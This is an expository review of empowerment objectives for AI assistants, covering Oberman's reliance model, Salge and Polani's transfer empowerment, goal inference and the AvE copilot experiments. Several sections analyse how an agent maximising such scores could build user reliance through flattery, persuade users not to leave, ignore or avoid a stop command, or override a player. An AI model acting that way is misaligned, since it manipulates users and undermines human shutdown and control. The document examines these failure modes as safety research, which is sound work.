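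Suppose a person will do A unless advised to do B, and follows that advice with probability $\varepsilon$. The assistant's influence is 0 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0, 0.32 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, 0.76 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, and 1 bit when the person always complies. An agent that maximises transfer empowerment therefore has a reason to make people more compliant. Good advice might achieve that, but so might flattery, or discouraging people from getting a second opinion. This is the manipulation objection, and it applies even if each piece of advice is harmless.

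Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how compliance could grow. In each round, the human does what the adviser's message directs with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

The term $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly the message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. If every message has $\eta = 0.1$ and reliance doesn't fade, it rises from 0 to 0.10 after one message and to 0.19 after two. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

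Oberman measures the human's power by what they could still guarantee for themselves if the adviser sent the worst possible messages. He proves that more reliance on the adviser never increases this guarantee, whatever the human wants. The guarantee can shrink even if the adviser only recommends what the human was already going to do, because the human could not resist if the advice changed.

The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the human could do, which seems realistic for a system that can write any text. It also assumes, less realistically, that a message has no effect on what people do when they don't comply with it. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that people able to use advice this way can guarantee at least as much as the people in his model, so his bounds may overstate their losses. He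 leaves open whether their power also declines steadily as reliance grows.

The adviser benefits from building reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. Its reward is the user's approval, and Oberman assumes that reliant users rate the same answer more highly. In his example, the reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1. Sent in the first round, it raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in each later round, discounted by 5 per cent a round. Over the 14 remaining rounds of a 15-round session, this adds up to 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. With one more round, the total is 0.102. The adviser therefore does best by building reliance in 16-round sessions but not in 15-round ones. If the session had no limit and reliance didn't fade, the adviser would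 build reliance for 64 rounds and stop when the user was following about 47 per cent of its advice.

This makes a check at launch nearly useless, because the human may not yet rely on the adviser at all. An external cap on reliance would limit how much of their guarantee people could lose, and resetting reliance often enough would remove the adviser's incentive to increase it. Neither measure would undo the effects of advice people had already followed.

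Oberman's results are theorems, and he offers no data on real chatbots. He calls the equation for reliance "deliberately a caricature". His conclusion about incentives also depends on reliant users giving extra approval, since without it the adviser has no reason to build reliance. An agent that maximised transfer empowerment would have a reason even without the extra approval, because it would be maximising its influence, and in Oberman's model more reliance never reduces the adviser's influence and usually increases it.

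### A heavier weight on the human

The designer might contain these dangers by giving human empowerment a heavier weight. This should work against the cruder ones, because an agent that kills or traps someone destroys most of that person's empowerment, and a large weight penalizes that loss heavily.

With any finite weight on the player's empowerment, however, the companion will still reduce that empowerment in return for enough influence over the player. If that weight is 0.5 and the weight on influence is 0.3, the companion would take 1 bit of empowerment from the player for 2 more bits of influence, since it gains 0.6 and loses 0.5. If the player's weight were doubled, the companion would need more than 3.3 bits of influence. That may be enough to prevent the trade in a dungeon, but an assistant with a screen can gain several bits just by having more things to display.

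Guckelsberger and colleagues also suggest ranking the terms, so that the companion maximises the player's empowerment first and considers its own influence only afterwards. It would then never make such a trade. But Salge and Polani's objection to strict rankings applies here too, because the companion would rarely consider the transfer term and might then have no reason to follow the player down the corridor.

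Persuasion is harder to limit because it may not reduce human empowerment. Empowerment is a channel capacity, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that capacity doesn't depend on what the human will actually do. A person who always follows a chatbot's advice but could ignore it therefore has the same capacity as before. If persuasion leaves human empowerment unchanged, giving human empowerment more weight in the agent's objective won't discourage it.

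The answer is different if the designer models compliance as Oberman does, so that advice sometimes overrides what the person intended. Suppose a person chooses between A and B, but with probability $\varepsilon$ does B regardless because the adviser recommends it. Their empowerment falls from 1 bit with no reliance to 0.32 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so a heavier weight on empowerment would discourage the agent from building reliance. This protection therefore depends on whether the designer counts someone who habitually defers as still free to refuse. That is hard to decide for a driver who follows directions out of habit, because they could turn the other way at any junction but may no longer know where it leads.

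Oberman rejects empowerment as a measure of what the human loses, because a loss in bits doesn't measure how far people can still get what they want. Salge and Polani kept human empowerment but replaced the agent's influence on the human with the human's influence on the agent. *AvE* (2020), a later study that tested assistants with real users, calls this a "human-centric approach".

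## The human's influence on the agent

Human-to-agent transfer empowerment is the channel capacity from the human's actions to the agent's later perceptions. Salge and Polani use it as a formal stand-in for responsiveness, because it is high when different human actions reliably lead to different situations for the agent. For example, if a lift has a sensor that reports its floor and eight working floor buttons, a passenger has 3 bits of influence over what the lift perceives. If every button sends the lift to the ground floor, the passenger has no influence.

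However, an agent that maximises this capacity has no reason to react in the way people want, and it may prefer not to be switched off.

### Stopping and copying

Salge and Polani illustrate the measure with two simulations of a human and a robot on a flat floor with obstacles. The human's actions are movements, and the robot's sensor reports only the robot's own position. For each position the robot might occupy, they calculate how much the human's next few movements could affect where the robot ends up, and they map the results.

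The first simulation uses the robot that shuts down when a person comes too close. A person standing just beyond the shutdown distance can step forward and stop the robot, or step back and leave it free to move. The robot's later position depends on this choice, so the map shows a ring of slightly higher transfer empowerment around the human, at the shutdown distance. Salge and Polani intend the shutdown as a simple substitute for the more complicated ways people might affect a robot.

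In the second simulation, the robot also moves in the same direction as the human whenever it has a clear view of them. Transfer empowerment is now high wherever the robot can see the human without being so close that it shuts down, and it peaks at some distance from them. A robot that moved to increase transfer empowerment would step out from behind an obstacle to let the human direct it, and would have no reason to crowd them.

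These maps show which positions a robot would choose if it already copied people. Salge and Polani programmed the copying themselves and involved no real people, so the maps don't show that a robot would learn to copy.

### Why this direction and not the other

The 2016 game companion maximised the agent's influence on the player, which was enough to make it follow the player down a corridor. Salge and Polani accept that maximising influence in either direction can keep an agent close to a person. They still prefer to maximise the human's influence on the agent, partly because the agent would then have to adapt rather than the human.

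A person can directly affect what a robot perceives by pushing it, or indirectly by waving to make it come over. The indirect route depends on the robot's reactions, which the robot can improve. If the robot maximises its own influence on the person, the indirect route depends on the person's reactions instead. Salge and Polani say that the robot cannot optimise those reactions and that the person should not have to.

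The claim that the robot cannot optimise people's reactions to it is doubtful for an agent that talks. In Oberman's model of advice, the adviser builds up people's reliance one message at a time, which makes them react to it more reliably. But this strengthens Salge and Polani's conclusion, because if an agent can train people to respond to it, designers have more reason not to reward it for doing so.

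Their other reason is that control over something both parties can affect is limited, so if one has complete control, the other has none. An agent that maximises its own influence therefore has a reason to take control from the human, while maximising the human's influence gives it a reason to hand control over.

### Sharing a lamp

Salge and Polani give no formula for this trade-off, but a simple model shows how it works. Suppose both parties can see a lamp that obeys the agent with probability $q$ and otherwise obeys the human. Neither sees the other's command, and each treats it as the toss of a fair coin. When the human commands "on", the lamp disobeys only if it is obeying the agent and the agent happens to have commanded "off". That has a probability of $q/2$, so the human has a switch that fails with probability $q/2$. By the same reasoning, the agent's switch fails with probability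 $(1-q)/2$. Their capacities are

$$C_{\text{human}} = 1 - h_2\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right), \qquad C_{\text{agent}} = 1 - h_2\!\left(\frac{1-q}{2}\right)$$

where $h_2(f)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $f$.

| Chance that the lamp obeys the agent | Human's influence (bits) | Agent's influence (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
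| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent would raise $q$ to 1 to maximise its own influence, or lower it to 0 to maximise the human's. The table also shows that a little interference greatly reduces the human's influence. When the agent takes over one command in five, the human loses 0.47 bits and the agent gains only 0.03. Equal sharing gives the lowest total influence because each party's commands are noise to the other. An agent that maximised a weighted sum of the two influences would therefore give full control of the lamp to whichever party had the larger weight.

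The game companion gave the player's empowerment a weight of 0.5, its own influence on the player 0.3, and its own empowerment 0.2. Because both parties can see the lamp, the last two terms both measure the agent's control over it, and their weights also add up to 0.5. An agent with these weights would be indifferent between leaving the lamp to the human and taking it over completely. If the weight of 0.3 went to the human's influence on the agent instead, the human's control would have a total weight of 0.8 and the agent's 0.2, so the agent would leave the lamp alone.

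The calculation changes if the agent can see the human's command before giving its own. Suppose the lamp obeys only the agent, but the agent always copies the human. The human now has a full bit of influence over the lamp, and so does the agent, since it could stop copying at any time. The two capacities add up to 2 bits even though the lamp has only two states. Control is no longer scarce by this measure, but the human's share depends on the agent continuing to cooperate. The human's capacity would be the same if their switch were wired directly to the lamp, although a person might care a great deal about the difference.

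The scarcity returns if we count the information that actually passes between the parties. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations can influence its actions, and show that this equals its environment's empowerment. They also prove a conservation law, under which the information flowing in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between the two parties' sequences of signals. If each signal is a single bit, ten exchanges can therefore carry at most 10 bits in both directions combined. While the agent copies the human, all of that information flows from the human to the agent, and the agent leaves its own bit of influence unused.

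### Reliable reactions that nobody wants

Salge and Polani acknowledge that transfer empowerment does not depend on which reaction follows which human action, as long as the pairing is consistent. A robot that goes left whenever the person goes right has the same transfer empowerment as one that copies them. People can learn a simple reversal like this, and the robot is then nearly as useful as one that copies them. But most of the many other consistent pairings are harder to learn.

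In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) faced this problem when they tried to train an interface, such as the controller of a prosthetic limb, without knowing what its user wanted to do. The user gives a command $x_t$, the interface turns it into an action, and the world moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$. An obvious score for the interface is $I(x_t; s_{t+1}\mid s_t)$, the information that the user's commands carry about the next state. This score depends on the commands people actually give, so it isn't a capacity, but it has the same weakness. Scrambling the letters on a keyboard makes typing much harder but leaves the score unchanged, because each key still types one letter.

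Their remedy assumes that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them. They add a second term, $I(s_t; x_t)$, which is high when the user's commands vary from state to state but follow predictably from the state. The variation matters because an interface could otherwise score well by frustrating users until they gave the same command every time. Together, the two terms simplify to

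$$I(x_t; s_{t+1}\mid s_t) + I(s_t; x_t) = I\big(x_t; (s_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

This sum doesn't always solve the problem of the scrambled keys. Suppose a device has four buttons with different effects. On a familiar layout, the user knows which button to press in each state and over time presses all four equally often, so the added term is 2 bits. The original term is zero, because anyone who knows the state can predict which button the user will press. On a scrambled layout, a confused user presses buttons at random, so the added term is zero and the original term is 2 bits. The sum is 2 bits for both layouts. Giving the added term more weight would favour the familiar layout, but Reddy and colleagues weight the terms equally.

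The case for their score therefore depends on the experiments, where confusion could reduce the total in other ways. For example, some people using a rotated mouse got stuck at the edge of the screen, where several commands may have had the same effect.

Reddy and colleagues first applied the score to more than 540,000 time steps of data from earlier studies, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played the game Lunar Lander. In four of the five datasets, people tended to do better with interfaces that had higher scores, and the average rank correlation was 0.43. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.) In every dataset, people performed best with the type of interface that had the highest average score.

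One of the Lunar Lander studies initially gave a strong negative correlation. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game, because a crashed lander can't move. The correlation became positive when Reddy and colleagues instead measured the commands' effect on the end of the game. They chose this longer delay after seeing how well players had done, so the positive result is weak evidence for the score. They describe the need to know the right delay in advance as the main limit on the method's generality.

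They then tested whether maximising the score would produce a good interface. Twelve people steered a cursor to a target with a mouse whose direction the interface had rotated by some angle. Each person tried five random angles and also used an adaptive interface that tested up to 30 angles in search of the highest score. After half an hour of training, people reached the target much faster with the adaptive interface than with random angles. Across people and angles, the rank correlation between score and performance was 0.87.

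The adaptive interface usually settled on either leaving the mouse's movement unchanged or reversing it completely. Participants found the reversal fairly easy, and one reported imagining the opposite of the usual movement. Two said rotations near 90 degrees were harder to control. The added term may have helped rule out these angles, but the score could not distinguish normal mouse movement from reversed movement.

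Participants agreed much more strongly that the system had improved over time when it was adaptive (5.83 on a seven-point scale, against 3.33 for random angles). Their ratings of feeling in control rose only from 4.08 to 4.92, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 12 participants, this doesn't rule out a real effect, but people's performance improved more clearly than their sense of control.

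The largest interface they trained had only eight adjustable numbers. Reddy, an expert user, used it to play Lunar Lander with hand gestures, usually avoiding a crash and occasionally landing. No gesture fired the left thruster without also firing the main engine. This mattered little for someone trying to descend, but the score did not account for the player's goal.

### Watching without responding

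Human-to-agent transfer empowerment counts any effect of the human's actions that reaches the agent's sensors. A robot with a good camera could therefore raise it just by watching. If a person can make 1,024 gestures that the camera can tell apart, they have 10 bits of influence over the robot's perceptions, even if the robot never responds. The robot could raise it further by using a sharper camera or following the person from room to room.

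Salge and Polani's simulations avoid this problem because the robot senses only its own position. The person can therefore affect what it senses only by changing where the robot goes. A real robot needs a camera to react to anyone, so the designer would have to exclude most of the camera's data from the calculation.

An agent that prefers to be influenced can end up with no influence of its own, as an experiment without people shows. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) trained simulated agents solely to maximize plasticity, the degree to which their actions depended on what they observed. In one world, the agent could enter a room where it moved freely or one where every action sent it to a random place. It chose the random room, which gave it more to react to. In a smaller world with two states and two actions, the agent ended up with about 0.92 bits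 of plasticity and no influence over what happened next.

These agents' objective did not depend on where the influence came from. Human-to-agent transfer empowerment counts only the influence of the human's actions, and random events lower the score by obscuring those actions. An agent maximising it would therefore avoid the random room. But it could still prefer a place where it can observe people in detail over one where it can help them.

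One way to rule out passive watching is to measure the influence on the agent's actions instead of its sensors. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, define transfer empowerment from party $k$ to party $j$ as

$$C_{k\to j}(s_t) = \max_{p(a^k_t)} I(A^k_t; A^j_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

Influence now counts only if party $j$ behaves differently because of it. A robot that recorded 1,024 gestures without responding would score zero. It could still score 10 bits by flashing a different pattern of lights for each gesture, so the new definition requires a response but not a useful one. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores whether a reaction is good. They add it to an ordinary reward for completing a task and rely on that reward to select good reactions.

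### Training agents to react to each other

They aimed to prevent a common failure in agents trained together. Such agents can learn to expect particular behaviour from their partners instead of reacting to what the partners do. All the parties in their experiments were artificial, but the set-up resembles a person directing a robot. A speaker knows which of several landmarks is the target and can send one symbol at a time. A listener has to move to the target and can identify it only from the speaker's symbols.

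The study compared three methods: a standard training method as the baseline, the same method with transfer empowerment added to the reward, and social influence, an earlier method that rewards the actual mutual information between agents' actions. Actual mutual information can be high only if the agents keep varying what they do, which may conflict with completing the task. Transfer empowerment measures capacity, which depends on how the listener would react if the speaker sent something else, so a pair can score well while the speaker repeats the one useful message.

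The simple task had three coloured landmarks and three symbols, so the speaker could assign a symbol to each colour. The challenging task had six uncoloured landmarks and five symbols, so the speaker had to guide the listener's movements. The hard task added six obstacles and hid the landmarks from the listener.

| Measure, after 10,000 training episodes | Baseline | Social influence | Transfer empowerment |
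|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to target, simple task | 0.221 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| Distance to target, challenging task | 0.440 | 0.949 | 0.460 |
| Distance to target, hard task | 0.520 | 1.076 | 0.440 |
| Obstacle collision rate, hard task | 0.603 | 0.220 | 0.266 |

On the simple task, transfer empowerment nearly doubled the listener's distance from the target. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that the extra reward interfered with an easy strategy. On the hard task, transfer empowerment brought the listener closer to the target and more than halved the collision rate. Social influence had a slightly lower collision rate, but left the listener about twice as far from the target as transfer empowerment did.

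The listener's behaviour suggests why reactivity helped on the hard task. Listeners trained with transfer empowerment learned to wait when the speaker sent a particular symbol, whereas the baseline listeners never used the waiting action. Waiting is usually a mistake in this task, so an agent trained only on results may abandon it before learning when it is useful. Transfer empowerment gives the agent a reason to keep waiting as a distinct response.

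Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) had earlier reported a similar pattern in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. On an easy version of the task, listeners trained with transfer empowerment reached the target in 91.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 92.0 per cent for the baseline. On a version with obstacles and too few symbols, they did so in 61.1 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for the baseline.

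The 2020 study also had three agents spread out to cover three landmarks. The success rate was 80.5 per cent for the baseline, 89.9 per cent with transfer empowerment and 95.9 per cent with joint empowerment, which measures how much all the agents' actions together can affect the next state. Joint empowerment also reduced collisions between three simulated cars at junctions from 12.7 to 5.6 per cent. It may be a better objective for a team, but it doesn't measure whether any one member responds to the others, so these results provide little evidence about an agent's responsiveness to a human.

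The evidence that transfer empowerment helps with difficult coordination tasks is encouraging. But the learning curves in the 2022 study average only three training runs, and neither study tested the agents with partners they hadn't trained with. Such a test would show most directly whether the agents had learned to react to others, and it would better resemble an assistant meeting a new user. Unlike these agents, that assistant would also have no task reward from which to learn which reactions are good.

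### Being stoppable and being stopped

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to avoid anyone who can switch it off. The ring in Salge and Polani's first simulation does not fully solve this serious safety problem. If the agent instead maximises the human's influence over it, it has a reason to stay where the human can switch it off, but only until the human decides to do so.

Suppose a robot responds to four commands: forward, left, right and stop. Each command leaves the robot in a different position, so the human has 2 bits of influence over its position. If the robot disconnected its stop button and treated "stop" as "forward", the human would have only three distinct options, or 1.58 bits. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the button working.

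Suppose the human presses the button and stopping is permanent. If the robot obeys, the human's later actions can't affect where it goes, so transfer empowerment falls to zero. If the robot ignores the button but keeps obeying the other three commands, transfer empowerment is still 1.58 bits. A greedy robot that can choose whether to obey will therefore ignore the button. It would bind itself in advance to obey if it could, because that adds 0.42 bits while the robot is running. Without that commitment, the human never really had the fourth option, and a robot that could predict its own behaviour would have counted only three.

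A restart button would help a little, because the human could then choose between leaving the robot off and restarting it. That choice is worth 1 bit if the robot's sensors register the difference. But a running robot that ignored "stop" would still score higher.

In Salge and Polani's simulations, the shutdown is automatic, so the robot cannot refuse it, but it could still try to avoid getting close enough to a person to be shut down. In the simulation with copying, transfer empowerment is lower inside the shutdown distance than just outside it, so a greedy robot would have a reason to back away from an approaching person.

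*Human Control* (2023) sets a more demanding standard, shutdown instructability. The agent must fully follow the human's instructions and must not inappropriately influence their decision to disengage. The paper proves that an agent meeting this standard benefits the human and preserves their control. Its running example is a chatbot whose user may or may not value the conversation.

A chatbot that maximised transfer empowerment could violate the rule about influence while obeying every instruction. If a user left for good, their capacity to affect the chatbot would fall to zero. Persuading them to stay preserves that capacity, since they could still leave at any moment. The chatbot therefore has a reason to keep people talking, including those who would be better off ending the conversation.

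A designer could require the agent to obey a stop command whatever its score, and use transfer empowerment only to guide its behaviour while it is running. That would deal with outright refusal, but preventing the agent from talking people out of stopping it would take a further rule about which kinds of persuasion are inappropriate, and that rule can't be derived from a capacity in bits.

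## Assistants that raise the human's own influence

Since 2020, several research groups have trained assistants that try to raise only the human's influence over their own future, leaving out transfer empowerment. They argue that a machine has trouble working out what people want, but that more influence over the future helps a person pursue almost any goal, and a machine can increase that influence without knowing the goal.

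The claim about goals is the least controversial. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) points out that people may act against their stated goals, change their preferences or not know what they want. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong version of someone's goal can do serious harm. It is also easy to find cases where a machine can help without knowing the goal. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot that clears them helps a person reach any room at the other end.

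Most of the dispute is about whether influence helps with almost any goal. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) argue that it does in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, where they apply the power-seeking argument to the person being assisted. If access to many future states is useful to agents with most goals, then an assistant that gives people such access should usually help them. Franzmeyer and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed in the worst case, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have since constructed cases where a person has a lot of influence but still cannot reach their goals.

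### Inferring the goal instead

The main alternative is to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this approach its standard form, which researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward,

$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$, but both know how likely each possible value was at the start. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, and the designer doesn't need to add either as a separate aim.

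The robot learns by watching. If $b(\theta)$ is its current belief, then after seeing the human take action $a^H$ in state $s$, its new belief is

$$b'(\theta)\propto \pi^H(a^H\mid s;\theta)\,b(\theta)$$

Here $\pi^H$ is a model of how a person with each goal would act. Suppose a robot initially assigns equal probability to a person heading for the kitchen or the study. In its model, a person going to the kitchen steps left 80 per cent of the time, and a person going to the study 20 per cent. After one step to the left, the robot assigns the kitchen a probability of 80 per cent, and after two, 94 per cent. It would assign the same probabilities if the person were going to the garden, which is not on its list, or stepping around a wet patch of floor. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the dependence of the robot's inference on the human's whole policy, not just on the observed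 action, as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

Maximising human empowerment ranks a robot's options in the same order as an assistance game does if the world is deterministic, each goal is a single state, people go to their goal whenever they can, and the robot in the assistance game has no idea which state the person wants. Suppose a person wants to reach one of 16 rooms in a building, and the robot can open only one of two doors. The left door leads to ten of the rooms and the right door to the other six. A robot that maximises human empowerment opens the left door, because it gives the person 3.32 bits of empowerment, compared with 2.58 for the right. A robot in an assistance game that considers all the rooms equally likely also opens the left door, because it gives the person a 10 in 16 chance of reaching the room they want, compared with 6 in 16 for the right.

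The two approaches differ once the robot learns something about what the person wants. If the person walks towards the door on the right and the robot becomes 90 per cent sure that they want a room behind it, the robot should open that door. If its confidence is justified, this lets the person reach the room they want nine times in ten, while opening the left door does so only one time in ten. But if the robot's model of people is so poor that its confidence means nothing, the left door is still the better choice.

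Goal inference should do better when there are few possible goals, the person's real goal is among them, and people behave roughly as the model predicts. Empowerment should do better when the list of goals is very long or wrong, or when acting on a bad guess would be harmful.

The approaches can also differ in what counts as help. In the blocked hallway, a robot could carry the person to the other end instead of clearing a path. If the shared reward depends only on arriving, an assistance game gives the robot no reason to prefer clearing the path. Human empowerment does, because it depends on what the person's own actions can achieve. An assistance game could also give the robot a reason to clear the path, but only if the robot considers that the person might want to walk.

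### Assistance via Empowerment

*AvE*, by Yuqing Du and colleagues, turned the argument into a training method called Assistance via Empowerment. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its reward is

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the agent and the human. The first term covers anything else the agent should do, such as avoiding collisions. The second is the agent's estimate of human empowerment, multiplied by a weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ that the designer chooses.

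Du and colleagues first compared empowerment with goal inference on a grid. A simulated human tries to walk straight to a goal but can't move the blocks in the way. The agent can move the blocks and see everything except the goal. The human starts either in a corner, trapped by two blocks, or in the centre, surrounded by four. Each figure comes from 100 trials with random goals, and a trial fails if the human hasn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The average number of steps, in brackets, excludes failed trials.

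| Assistant | Human starts in a corner | Human starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the real goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the real goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Faster substitute for empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
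| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

The results match the prediction. When the list of goals is short and correct, inference always succeeds and is faster, nearly twice as fast from the centre, but it often fails when the list is long or incorrect.

The goal-inference agent sometimes puts a block on top of the real goal. The human then waits beside the block, the agent learns nothing from the waiting, and neither moves again. An agent maximising empowerment would remove the block because it limits where the human can go. But a goal-inference agent with a better model of people would also solve this problem, because someone who stands next to a block probably wants something underneath it. The comparison therefore covers only one fairly simple form of goal inference. Du and colleagues also start with the human trapped because help matters most there, but this makes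 increasing freedom of movement an especially good objective.

### Variance in place of capacity

Calculating empowerment takes too long for an agent that has to learn while a person is playing. Du and colleagues therefore replaced it with a measure of how varied the reachable outcomes are. The program simulates several sequences of random actions from the current state and returns the variance of the final states.

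Variance is quick to compute, but it can rank situations in the opposite order from empowerment, because it measures how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many of them the actor can choose between. Suppose an actor moves on a line and is equally likely to end up at any position it can reach. If it can reach only −5 or 5, it has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25. If it can reach any of the five integer positions from −2 to 2, it has 2.32 bits but a variance of only 2.

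Noise is another problem, because gusts of wind that scatter a drone make its final positions more varied while giving the pilot less influence over them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute for empowerment assumes noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions. In its favour, they show that it peaks when a pendulum is upright, as true empowerment does, but they leave a rigorous study of its properties for later.

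### Landing with a copilot

They tested the substitute on Lunar Lander, where the player must land a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. People find this hard. A copilot program receives data on the lander's motion and the player's last 20 commands, but not on where the flags are. It can replace a command it estimates to be much worse than the best alternative.

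Du and colleagues trained one copilot on landing success alone and another on landing success plus the variance bonus. They gave the bonus a weight of 0.001, which had worked best among values from 0.00001 to 10. They first tested the copilots with simulated players. A player that chose the wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed in 11.6 per cent of games without a copilot, 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the bonus. The bonus made almost no difference for a player that usually repeated its last action, which landed in 37.3 per cent of games with the bonus and 38.4 per cent with the ordinary copilot. These figures are for the copilot that suited each player best.

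Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot after 25 practice games. Improvement with practice could have skewed the comparison, so the researchers varied the order of the copilots. They also didn't tell participants how the copilots differed. *AvE* reports an average success rate of 17 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the bonus, a highly significant difference.

Participants also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 on a seven-point scale, against 5.55). They rated it higher on whether they had sufficient control (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the lander became steadier but responded less to the side thrusters. As in Reddy and colleagues' experiment with the rotated mouse, performance improved more clearly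 than the feeling of control.

This is good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that an assistant can do without goals. Although the copilot couldn't see the flags, its training rewarded it for landing between them, which was the player's actual goal.

The bonus also did not specifically measure the player's influence. The player and the copilot steer the same lander, and the simulations estimate where it could go under random commands, regardless of who gives them. Ignoring the player completely would not reduce the copilot's bonus as long as the lander stayed manoeuvrable. When the researchers set the bonus's weight too high, the copilot overrode the player to hover in the air.

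### Counting another agent's choices

To calculate human empowerment, Du and colleagues' agent needs a simulator and a list of the actions a person could take. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching. Their experiments involve an artificial "leader" with a goal and a helper that is never told what the goal is. The helper tries to increase one of three measures of the leader's choice:

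- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might reach in $n$ steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, $H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t)$.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three use the leader's actual policy, so the helper doesn't have to consider everything the leader could do. The helper calculates the entropy with its own actions held fixed, so that it doesn't count its own movements as the leader's choices.

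Under the same policy, mutual information is entropic choice minus the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the actions are known. Entropic choice therefore counts chance variation as choice. A person sliding down an icy slope might end up in many places, which gives them high entropic choice but very little influence. The two measures are equal when the world is deterministic.

Immediate choice can also reward indecision. If a leader is equally likely to take either of two doors, it has 1 bit of immediate choice. If it takes the left door nine times in ten, it has 0.47 bits. A helper could raise that figure by making the left door less attractive. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader usually chooses better actions but always keeps some randomness. A leader that was certain what to do would have no immediate choice.

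The helper was first tested on small grids. In one, the leader can reach an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that holds a door open. Helpers that looked far enough ahead stood on the switch. In another, the apple is in a dead end, and the helper only has to stay out of the way. A helper that looked only a short way ahead and put a high value on the leader's future choices blocked the entrance, because the leader has few options in a dead end. Helpers that looked further ahead did not block it.

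Assistance via Empowerment was even more sensitive to the horizon in these tests. Across horizons from 1 to 12 steps, the helper opened the door only at 2 to 5 and kept out of the way only at 1 and 2, so only a two-step horizon worked in both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the method, as implemented, partly measures the helper's empowerment as well as the leader's.

In a larger foraging game, the leader and helper have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice became about as useful as one rewarded for collecting apples. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from three pursuers. The leader was caught less often when the helpers were rewarded for its immediate choice than when they shared its reward, probably because immediate choice gives the helpers feedback at every step, whereas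 the leader's main penalty comes only when a pursuer catches it.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried a non-spatial task, in which a helper distributes three types of resource to two consumers who each want only two of them. When the helper distributed them at random, 34 per cent of the consumers' attempts to use a resource failed. The failure rate was about 8 per cent both for a helper that maximised choice and for one trained on the consumers' preferences.

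No people took part in these experiments. In the foraging and tag games, the researchers also calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, so only the smaller tests provide evidence on whether a helper can learn it by observation. The results are encouraging, especially where the helpers did as well as those trained on the real goal. But a measure based on the leader's behaviour isn't entirely independent of the leader's goals, because those goals shape its behaviour.

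### Effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues also measure what a person actually does, but they keep the term that subtracts noise. They start with the information that the human's current action $a^H_t$ carries about a later state $s^+$:

$$I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s_t,a^H_t)}{P(s^+\mid s_t)}\right]$$

The later state comes from a random number of steps ahead. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 determines how far ahead it tends to be, about ten steps on average when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Effective empowerment adds up this information over the whole interaction, counting later moments less:

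$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies that the human and the robot actually follow. This sum rewards an agent for bringing the human to states where they will have influence later, whereas a greedy agent would consider only the next state.

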